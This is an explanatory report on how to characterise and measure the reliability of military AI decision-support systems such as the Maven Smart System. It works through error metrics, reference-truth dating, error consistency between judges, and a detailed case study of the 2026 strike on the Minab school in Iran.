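# Characterising and measuring the reliability of military AI decision-support systems

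## What military decision-support systems do and what reliability means

A military decision-support system is software whose output informs a person's decision. The output may be a box around a vehicle in drone video, a summary of intelligence reports, an estimate of where a convoy is heading or a plan of attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such software to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train much of it on data to pick out tanks in live video, translate intercepted radio traffic or draft a briefing. Militaries want it because their sensors collect more data than their analysts can review, and a staff that understands a situation sooner can act sooner.

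Writers do not agree on how to define an AI decision-support system. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) list six functions that such a system performs: it ingests data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares a common store of knowledge and connects directly to existing systems. These functions describe a large platform. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also includes small tools, such as a route planner or a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The wider definition suits an evaluator better because a small tool can mislead a commander as badly as a large one.

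### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time, whereas a person decides whether to act on the output of a decision-support system. Holland Michel maintains that the person still makes the decision even when they do exactly what the software proposed, and the ICRC holds that legal responsibility stays with that person and the commanders above them.

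The same target-recognition software can support a human decision or form part of an autonomous weapon. It could mark vehicles for an analyst, or direct a weapon that fires on them unaided. Even when a person is involved, they may not examine the output closely. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the software had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, so it cannot establish how common the behaviour is, but it does show why we cannot infer how often the output is wrong from the fact that a human makes the decision.

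The distinction also matters in policy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. By early 2026 every US combatant command (the top-level headquarters that direct operations) held licences for it, and that October the Marine Corps opened it to the whole service (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

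Data first come in from satellites, drones, radars and written intelligence reports; Manson counts more than 179 feeds. Computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled images then search the imagery for military objects. Yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Another tool proposes a weapon and munition for each target.

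*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how people work with these parts in the version that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps refined through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Intelligence analysts review the images the software has highlighted. The system passes strike requests along the chain of command for approval, and analysts store their damage assessments in it after the strike. What each person can see depends on their role and clearance. Developers have since added large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and US officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

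A wrong label can therefore carry through to a strike decision. If a vision model marks a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, the mark appears on the map, the recommender pairs it with a munition, and the officer who approves the strike sees a tidy proposal several steps removed from the original mistake. Holland Michel calls this a cascading error.

Maven also varies between users and changes over time. Users choose which algorithms to run on their data, at least 21 companies have helped develop it, and the corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles of building and testing. The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A single figure for Maven's reliability would therefore average over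 tasks that have very little in common. In the best-known finding about Maven, Probasco found that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. This finding concerns staffing and efficiency, and doesn't show what share of the nominated targets the system had identified correctly.

### Descriptions, forecasts and recommendations

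The ICRC gives an example of the kind of output that developers are working towards: a vehicle is, with 85% confidence, an enemy battle tank; it poses a threat; and the best course is to strike it with long-range artillery. The user reads this as one message, but a tester has to separate the description, the forecast and the recommendation it contains.

The statement "the vehicle is an enemy tank" is a description. It was true or false when the sensor recorded the scene, and an evaluator can compare it with the reference truth, a record of what was actually there that can itself be wrong.

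Judging the threat means forecasting what the crew will do. Nobody can score the forecast until the outcome is known, and a single outcome is weak evidence of its quality. If a system gives a 70% chance that a convoy will cross a bridge and the convoy stays put, the forecast may still have been good, so the evaluator needs many such forecasts and their outcomes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Predicting a missile's path is the first kind. An enemy commander's next move remains partly uncertain however much data a staff collects, so even the best possible forecasting tool would often get it wrong.

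An evaluator cannot check the advice to use artillery against a known correct answer. The commander carries out one option and never learns how the others would have gone, and the best option depends on how much the commander cares about speed, ammunition and the risk to nearby civilians. The evaluator can still check whether the advice is based on accurate information, whether the unit could carry it out, whether it stays within legal and operational limits, and how it compares with the plans of competent officers.

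Some outputs look like descriptions but are much harder to check. Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly through journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, uses phone records, social media connections and changes of address to score how likely individuals are to pose a threat. A photograph can't establish whether someone is a fighter, so an evaluator who treated such a score like a tank detection would badly overrate the evidence for it.

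These differences support Wood and colleagues' main argument that criticisms of one type of military AI need not apply to another. They compare Clearview AI's face-matching software with an audio tool from the company Primer that transcribes and summarises Russian radio traffic. Bias about people's appearance and false matches are serious concerns for the face-matching software but hardly arise for the audio tool. The audio tool, however, might raise an alert over a harmless local expression if developers trained it on the wrong dialects. For the same reason, one system's good record at finding tanks is not evidence that another will summarise intercepted calls well.

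Their taxonomy deliberately leaves out the context of use, which matters a great deal for reliability. The same face matcher may perform well at a well-lit checkpoint and poorly on photographs of the dead. But all the trained systems share one weakness, whatever their task.

### Why a trained model gives its best match

The range calculator mentioned earlier uses a formula that a person wrote. Given the same fuel and speed, it returns the same range, and an engineer can check the formula.

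A trained image model has no such formula for "missile launcher". During training, developers give it many labelled images, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The model then calculates how well a new image fits each label, based on the training images, and returns the label that fits best. If, to use invented numbers, "lorry" scores 0.48, "missile launcher" 0.41 and "bus" 0.11, the screen shows "lorry". Nothing in this calculation checks what is standing in the field. If the training images included no vehicles of that type, the model will usually still return the nearest label, unless its designers gave it some way to abstain.

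Language models apply the same principle to text. They compute which words are likely to come next, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. CSET warns that they can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Giving the model access to a database of reports helps, but somebody still has to check the model's summaries against the reports.

Holland Michel adds that trained models may give different outputs for the same input. This is true of many language models, which often choose partly at random among likely words. An unaltered image model normally gives the same answer each time it sees an identical image, but its answer may change when the image differs slightly. Repeating a test on the same image is therefore a poor check of reliability, because the model can give the same wrong answer every time.

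### Counting errors with a four-cell table

For a yes-or-no description, every case falls into one of four cells. In an invented example, a system examines 1,000 vehicles in drone imagery, of which 50 are military. The base rate (the share of cases in which the thing sought is present) is therefore 5%.

| | Really military | Really civilian |
|---|---|---|
| System reports "military" | 40 hits | 19 false alarms |
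| System does not report "military" | 10 misses | 931 correct rejections |

A false alarm reports something that is not there, here a civilian vehicle with a military label. A miss is a failure to report something that is there. Three common measures come from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system got right: (40 + 931) / 1,000 = 97.1%.
- Precision is the share of its "military" reports that were right: 40 / (40 + 19) = 67.8%.
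- Recall is the share of the military vehicles that it found: 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%.

The 97.1% accuracy is only about two points higher than the 95% that a program would score on the same vehicles if it never reported anything. An officer looking at a yellow box needs to know the precision, and here about one box in three is wrong. The system also missed one military vehicle in five, so recall matters to an officer who wants to know whether a road is clear. When software searches open terrain, accuracy can't be calculated because nobody can say how many empty places it correctly left alone, but precision and recall don't require that count.

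Precision also depends on where a system is used. In a district where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same system might still find 80% of them and mislabel 2% of the civilian ones. It would then produce 8 hits and about 20 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 29% with no change to the software.

Users can trade one error for the other. Most detectors score each object and report those above a cut-off. If a lower cut-off in the original test raised the hits from 40 to 46 and the false alarms from 19 to 79, recall would rise to 92% and precision would fall to about 37%, so a supplier who quotes only one of these figures tells the buyer very little.

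### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness

Accuracy, in its broad sense, is how closely a system's outputs agree with the reference truth in a given set of cases. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training tool developed with the British defence laboratory Dstl, defines reliability as the ability to perform the intended functions consistently within defined operating limits, and robustness as the ability to cope with inputs and situations outside the intended design without failing catastrophically. It treats security, the protection of the system and its data against attack, separately.

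Whether a drop in performance is a matter of reliability or robustness depends on the operating conditions in the specification. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco that an algorithm's performance had dropped as the weather shifted. The drop was a failure of reliability if the developers had promised performance in that weather, but if they had promised it only for clear skies, it showed how robust the algorithm was. Nobody can distinguish the two cases without a written statement of operating conditions (sensor, viewing angle, weather, terrain, type of target).

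A system is trustworthy for a particular use when there is good evidence that it will perform well enough and that its users can find out when it does not. Trust is an attitude that people can hold without such evidence. Reliance is what users do with an output, whether they accept it, check it or reject it.

Official principles require reliability but don't specify how much. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its AI systems to be "suitably reliable" and to perform "within acceptable performance parameters", and it wants those parameters regularly reviewed and tested. The US Department of Defense in 2020 and NATO in 2021 adopted principles that also call for reliability and for testing within defined uses, but neither set a figure. There is a reasonable case for this, since no single figure could suit both a spare-parts forecast and a target nomination. But someone must then choose a figure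 for each use and defend it.

### The order of an evaluation

The evaluator's work follows a sequence, because most steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

1. State the task, decide which software, data and people belong to the system under test, and settle what will count as reference truth.
2. Describe the errors by kind, severity, pattern, cause and ease of detection.
3. Estimate how often each kind occurs, and how uncertain a limited test leaves that estimate.
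4. Compare the system's confidence scores with the share of its outputs that prove right.
5. Repeat the measurements across the operating conditions in which a unit would use the system.
6. Feed the system poor, incomplete, outdated and falsified inputs and measure how far performance falls.
7. Judge plans and written assessments, which have no single right answer, against criteria fixed beforehand.
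8. Measure how people perform with the system and without it.
9. Report the results and decide which uses they support, and under what limits.
10. Go on measuring once the system is in service, because the software, the surroundings and the enemy will all change.

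## Defining the task, the system boundary and the truth to test against

An evaluator makes four choices before running any test: what question the output answers; which software, data and people belong to the system; what counts as one case; and where the correct answers come from. The same software can look excellent or dangerous depending on these choices, and a buyer who sees only the final score can't tell what they were.

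### The question that the output answers

Suppose a system marks a building on a satellite image as "military". The label could mean that the building looks like the military buildings in the training images, that armed forces used it when the satellite took the image, or that they use it now. A model can classify appearance very accurately and still be wrong about present use, because a barracks converted into a school may look the same from above.

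A written task statement removes the ambiguity. For example, it might read: "From images no more than 14 days old, report every building in the district that armed forces use on the date of the report." A tester can use that sentence to judge whether an output is wrong, because it specifies the area, the date and the maximum age of the images.

Some requests are too vague to test. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares cryptography with AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. People who use a cipher know what they want from it, and it has failed if the enemy reads the message. A request for "the right advice or analysis" has no such check, and neither does a recommendation to use artillery. An evaluator can still make progress by splitting the request into narrower questions that somebody can later answer. For example, "Is the enemy about to attack?"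 might become "How many bridging vehicles have moved to the river since Monday?"

### Which parts count as the system

In the narrowest test, the tester feeds images to the model alone and compares its labels with the reference truth. Each part of the system that the tester adds brings in failures that a narrower test can't reveal.

| What the test covers | A failure that it can reveal |
|---|---|
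| Model | The model mislabels a lorry in a clear test image |
| Model and sensor | It mislabels the lorry only in the blurred video that the drone sends back |
| Model, sensor and databases | The label is right, but the software attaches it to an old entry about the site |
| All of these and the interface | The entry's date appears on a page that nobody opens |
| All of these, the users and their procedures | An officer sees the old date and has no time to check it |

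Müller and colleagues argue for the widest boundary, treating the machine, its developers, its users and the "integrators" who fit it into an existing organisation as one system. They observe that after a failure people commonly blame either the design or the user and overlook how the two were brought together. Their example is the Japanese navy's use of codes in 1942. The Americans suspected that the codeword "AF" stood for Midway, so they broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed the target of their coming attack. Testing the mathematics behind a cipher would not have revealed the weakness, which was the habit of reusing codewords.

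Testing with a wide system boundary costs more and takes longer. If the system fails, the evaluator may also struggle to tell which part caused the failure, which is a good reason to test the parts separately as well. But an evaluator who draws a narrow boundary should record who is responsible for testing everything outside it.

### Which unit to score

Stadelmann, in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, shows how much depends on the unit. Stadelmann's wider thesis is that machines err differently from people, but this example comes from factory inspection and needs only arithmetic. A model judges 95% of images correctly. Some items are so large that the software has to inspect them as 30 separate images. The chance that all 30 judgements are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times:

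1 − 0.95³⁰ = 1 − 0.215 = 78.5%

So a model that is wrong on one image in twenty makes at least one error on nearly four items in five.

Stadelmann calls this the chance of misclassifying the item, which is correct only if one wrong image label is enough to make the verdict wrong. That would be the case if the item was sound and the factory rejected any item with even one suspect image. If the 30 images all showed the same object, the software took the majority label and errors were independent, the chance of more than half the labels being wrong would be below one in a trillion.

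The calculation also assumes the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one image doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. Stadelmann doesn't state this assumption, and it often doesn't hold for drone video. Successive frames share the same light, angle and vehicle, so a model that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher in one frame will probably do so again in the next.

In the extreme case, all 30 images of an item are right or wrong together. Only 5% of items then contain any errors, but each of those contains 30. In a middle case, the images fall into six groups of five, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. Accuracy per image is 95% throughout, and the average number of errors per item stays at 1.5. Majority voting also helps less when errors cluster,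 and in the extreme case the majority is wrong on 5% of items. Because accuracy per image doesn't determine the error rate for whole items, an evaluator who cares about whole items has to measure that rate directly.

A military decision-support system can be scored by image, object, target nomination or decision. Scoring by image gives more weight to objects that stay in view longer. A launcher visible for ten minutes appears in sixty times as many frames as one visible for ten seconds, although missing either could matter equally. Scoring by object gives each launcher the same weight.

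A target nomination combines several claims and is wrong if any of them is wrong. In an invented example, the label is right 95% of the time, the coordinates 98%, and the database entry on the site's use 90%. If the errors are independent, 83.8% of nominations are right in every respect (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90). Raising label accuracy to 99% would lift this to 87.3%, but raising database accuracy to 99% would lift it to 92.2%, so a supplier who reported only label accuracy would leave out the largest source of error.

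Scoring decisions also measures how the officer responds to the nomination. The officer may reject a wrong nomination or a good one, so the decisions can be better or worse than the system's outputs.

### Establishing and dating the reference truth

In most image tests, the reference truth is a set of labels that people gave the pictures. As Stadelmann explains, developers usually set aside part of their labelled data for testing, and the model picks up human biases from the rest. Testing against labels from the same set therefore hides some errors. If the labellers always mistook one kind of grain store for an ammunition bunker, the model would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. To find such an error, the evaluator needs answers from a separate source, such as a visit to the site or a test range where staff placed every vehicle.

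If 3% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect system will score about 97%, and a small gap between two good systems may be due entirely to bad labels.

Reference truth also goes out of date. Suppose a register lists 100 military sites, five of which have since passed to civilian use. One system simply repeats the register, while another uses new images and correctly reports all five changes. A test against the register would score the first system at 100% and the second at 95%, although their real accuracy is 95% and 100%, so it would rank the less accurate system higher.

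Every entry in the reference truth should therefore record its source, the date somebody last observed the site and the date somebody last edited the entry. If an entry shows only its edit date, a spelling correction can make a ten-year-old judgement look new. Where the last observation is too old for the task, the tester should count the case as unknown and report the number of such cases.

### The strike on the school at Minab

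On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and satellite images show that it was later walled off. Amnesty International dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and separate entrances were apparently finished by 2017, and that a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The site's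 military classification had once been correct, but nobody updated it after the school was separated from the compound.

At least one intelligence analyst noticed the alterations and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

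The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the play markings had appeared. If both reports are right, the old images may well have shown a school, and their age alone doesn't explain the error.

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, based the target coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that United Nations investigators concluded the building was the intended point of impact. On that evidence, the missile hit what the planners had aimed at, and the error was in their information about the site.

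### Conflicting accounts of the part played by AI

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), written by a Semafor editor three weeks after the strike, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. According to them, reviewers check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something looks odd, can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. The sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this comparison.

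The Los Angeles Times' sources give AI a larger part. The site went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the list-building that used to take hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said some Central Command personnel relied on the software too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software.

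Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, who may have reasons to protect a colleague, a budget or a contract. The later account deserves more weight on events inside Central Command because its sources took part in the investigation. The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left a wrong entry in a database, software passed it on, and some users assumed that the software had checked it. Neither account claims that a vision or language model misidentified the school as a military building. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure doesn't show that Claude suggested the school.

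Much of the dispute is therefore about the system boundary, or what counts as "the AI". There is no public evidence that the trained models failed, but the larger system of Maven, its data and its users recommended a school as a target.

Albergotti also suggests that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a web search could have found the school and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. That is plausible if somebody builds and runs a tool to make such checks. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well it works without a count of the outdated entries it missed.

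The procedures around the software had changed too. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site. Military doctrine also includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. If an evaluator had tested the system with a full civilian-harm team, the tested system would have differed from the one in use by February.

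### Official findings and the casualty figures

The Pentagon opened a formal command investigation in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). ARY News reported that month that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the Los Angeles Times found in September that the United States had still not done so publicly. In October officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, although it had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had still not stated the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

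The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The report isn't legally binding, and the US State Department rejected it.

Even the number of people killed in the Minab school strike is unsettled. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count, *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* (Hindustan Times) gives the UN mission's, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives a further count.

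| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| UN mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 | Hindustan Times |
| "Independent investigators" | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Press account, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most | Gulf News |
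| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 | Livingstone |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 | Fox News |
| Press account, November | More than 170 | Not given | 72news.ru |

The death tolls differ partly because the sources counted different things. The prosecutor's count of 156 includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Gulf News gives a UN total of at least 178 for two strikes, and subtracting the 22 people killed in the town of Lamerd leaves 156. ARY News reports 168 pupils and 14 teachers, but it may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of pupils.

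The prosecutor's itemised count is easier to check than the rounder early figures, but it also comes from an Iranian official. The US government had not confirmed a toll when Fox News reported in March, and a journalist quoted in that report objected that every figure available at the time came from the Iranian authorities.

### Why a test of the model would have missed the outdated entry

Even a test showing that Maven's vision models were 99% accurate on labelled images would have had no bearing on Minab. According to published accounts, the compound came into Maven as an existing database entry, so its classification didn't depend on a model recognising anything. Including the site among the test images might not have helped either. If the testers had taken their reference labels from the target database, a model that labelled the building a school would have been marked wrong.

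A test that could expose the problem would score target nominations. The evaluators would draw a random sample of database entries, and a separate team would establish each site's present use from recent images, maps and business listings, without seeing how the database classifies it. The usual staff would then process the sample at wartime speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 400 entries prove outdated. The software flags six of them, the staff catch four more, and ten reach the approving officer as valid targets. Half of the outdated entries would then have got through, even if the vision model performed well in the same exercise.

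Two easier checks address the gaps that officials described at Minab. An evaluator can enter a harmless dummy note in each tool analysts use and see whether it appears beside the matching target entry. The evaluator can also ask staff which checks they believe the software performs, then compare their answers with the contract and with what the software does when given a ten-year-old entry. Loss or falsification of data during use needs separate tests, but the Minab entry was wrong before anyone loaded it.

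## Describing errors by kind, severity, pattern and cause

An evaluator who has a task statement and a dated reference truth can mark each output right or wrong. The number of wrong outputs is of little help in deciding how to use the system, because a commander also needs to know which mistakes to expect, how much harm they could do and whether anyone would notice them in time. An error profile therefore describes a system's errors by number, kind, severity, pattern, cause and ease of detection.

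### Direction and cost

In an invented example, two systems each examine the same 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles, and each makes 100 mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 20 |
| Misses | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Cost if a false alarm counts 10 and a miss 1 | 820 | 280 |
| Cost if a false alarm counts 1 and a miss 10 | 280 | 820 |

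The two systems have the same accuracy and precision, so a supplier could quote both figures without revealing that the systems make different kinds of error. To compare them, the evaluator has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm could lead to a strike on a family car, the evaluator might count it as ten times worse than a miss. System A, with 80 false alarms and 20 misses, then has a weighted error score of 80 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 820. System B, with 20 false alarms and 80 misses, scores 20 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 280, so it is the better system for this use. If the system warns convoys of ambushes, a false alarm may cause only a detour, while a miss could get people killed. Swapping the weights to reflect this makes A the better system, with a score of 280 against 820 for B.

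The table leaves out a third option, a program that never reports anything. It would miss all 100 military vehicles and raise no false alarms, so it would also be 90% accurate. Under the first set of weights, its weighted errors would total only 100, far less than B's. A buyer who used those weights to compare only A and B would choose B, even though using neither would be better.

The weights are a judgement about harm and can't be derived from test data. Somebody with authority over the mission should set them before the test, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose which system scores best.

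### What was confused with what, and how badly

The 80 false alarms from system A could be 80 farm lorries or 80 ambulances. A confusion table shows which they were by setting each vehicle's true type against the label the system gave it. Mistaking farm lorries for similar-looking army lorries is understandable, and more training images might fix it. Mislabelling even a few ambulances would be a reason to stop using the system for targeting, because the law of war gives ambulances special protection.

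Some outputs are numbers, such as a position, a headcount or an arrival time, and these can be wrong by a little or a lot. An average error doesn't show how much the individual errors vary. Suppose one system places each of ten vehicles 30 metres from its true position, while another places nine of them 5 metres away and the tenth 255 metres away. The average error is 30 metres in both cases. The second system is much better for nine vehicles, but its position for the tenth could be in the next street. The evaluator should therefore report the largest errors alongside the average.

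The harm an error does depends on the action that follows. An incorrect detection may send a drone back for a second look, which takes a few minutes, or it may lead to a missile launch, which nobody can undo. Evaluators should therefore assess severity separately for each use of the system, recording both the likely harm and how long anyone has to reverse the decision.

### Random errors, systematic errors and bias

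With a random error, the system mislabels a lorry in one image and labels it correctly in the next, for no identifiable reason. A systematic error recurs whenever certain conditions are present. A tester can tell the two apart by showing the system new images of the same vehicles, taken from other angles and on other days. If the mistakes keep occurring with particular vehicles or conditions, they are systematic, and taking more pictures of the same kind won't remove them.

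For an evaluator, bias is a systematic error that leans the same way across an identifiable group of cases, which may be people, vehicles or buildings. Holland Michel, in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, traces it to systematic differences between the conditions developers coded or trained a system for and those in which soldiers use it. He cites reports that a person in Gaza who regularly changes phone number can, when other indicators are also present, be coded as a combatant. Civilians there often change numbers because they lose their phones or their service during the fighting. Similarly, in a country where road crews work at night because it is cooler, software might mistake men digging beside a road for insurgents planting bombs.

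Evaluators can measure bias by splitting the results into groups. Suppose a system raises 45 false alarms among 900 civilian vehicles, a rate of 5%. If 30 of them come from the 100 pick-up trucks in the test, the rate is 30% for pick-ups and under 2% for the other civilian vehicles. In a farming district where half the civilian vehicles are pick-ups, the system would wrongly flag about 16% of civilian vehicles, and most of the people at risk would be farmers.

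Holland Michel warns readers not to believe anyone who claims to have "debiased" an AI system, because every system is biased against something in some context. No test can rule out every bias, but developers can still reduce one they have found. If new training images cut the rate for pick-ups from 30% to 5%, the farmers are safer, even though some other bias surely remains.

Changes over time can also produce systematic errors. Stadelmann imagines a model that ranks a site highly because it resembles places where hostile forces gathered in earlier conflicts, although a civilian supply operation with the same features now runs there. In a second hypothetical case, software flags only sharp departures from normal activity, so it misses movement patterns that shift slowly over weeks. An experienced analyst might have worried about both changes.

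### Cause

Identical errors can have different causes and so need different repairs. The software may label a lorry a "missile launcher" because the video was blurred, because the training images included no lorries of that type, because someone set the cut-off too low or because it matched the lorry to an old database entry. The tester can often find the cause by replacing one part at a time. If a sharp image of the same lorry gets the right label, the blur probably caused the error. Serious errors often require several faults at once, so the profile should allow for more than one cause.

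### Whether two judges err on the same cases

Militaries often rely on an analyst or a second model to catch a model's mistakes. This works only if the checker and the model make mistakes on different cases, and their accuracy figures don't show whether they do.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, to whether each judge was right or wrong on each case. In an invented example, a system and an analyst separately label the same 1,000 vehicles, and each gets 900 right.

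| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 860 | 40 |
| System wrong | 40 | 60 |

They are right together or wrong together on 920 cases, so the observed agreement is 92%. Much of this would happen by chance, because two accurate judges are usually both right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which gives an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

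κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means that the two judges err on the same cases, 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means that their errors overlap less than that. If the errors were unrelated, the analyst would correctly label 90 of the 100 vehicles that the system got wrong. Here the analyst gets only 40 of them right, although each judge's overall accuracy is the same in both cases. An analyst who sees the system's answer first may get even fewer right.

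Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to sixteen image-recognition networks. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In one experiment, where the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The networks agreed with each other far more than people did. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks with quite different designs, so a second network may be a poor check on the first.

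These networks dated from 2020 or earlier, and the pictures were deliberately odd. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test with distorted images, found kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. The gap persists, but the two sets of figures can't be used to measure how fast it is closing because they come from different images. Neither experiment involved trained analysts studying drone video for minutes at a time. An evaluator who wants to know whether a unit's analysts would catch a system's errors has to test this with those analysts.

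Kappa also has limits that matter for accurate systems. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two judges are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap. This interpretation does not hold when their accuracies differ. If a system is right 95% of the time and an analyst 75%, kappa cannot exceed 0.27, even if the analyst errs on every case the system gets wrong. If one judge makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does.

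The estimate is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the uncertainty range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. When they reanalysed earlier results, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between individual models did not.

Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If one calls a bus a tank and the other calls it an ambulance, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often with more accurate models, and with models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also corrects for questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, which even unrelated models would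 tend to give.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. If a headquarters asks three such models whether an attack is coming and gets "no" from all three, the second and third answers add little evidence to the first.

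### Whether human and machine errors differ in kind

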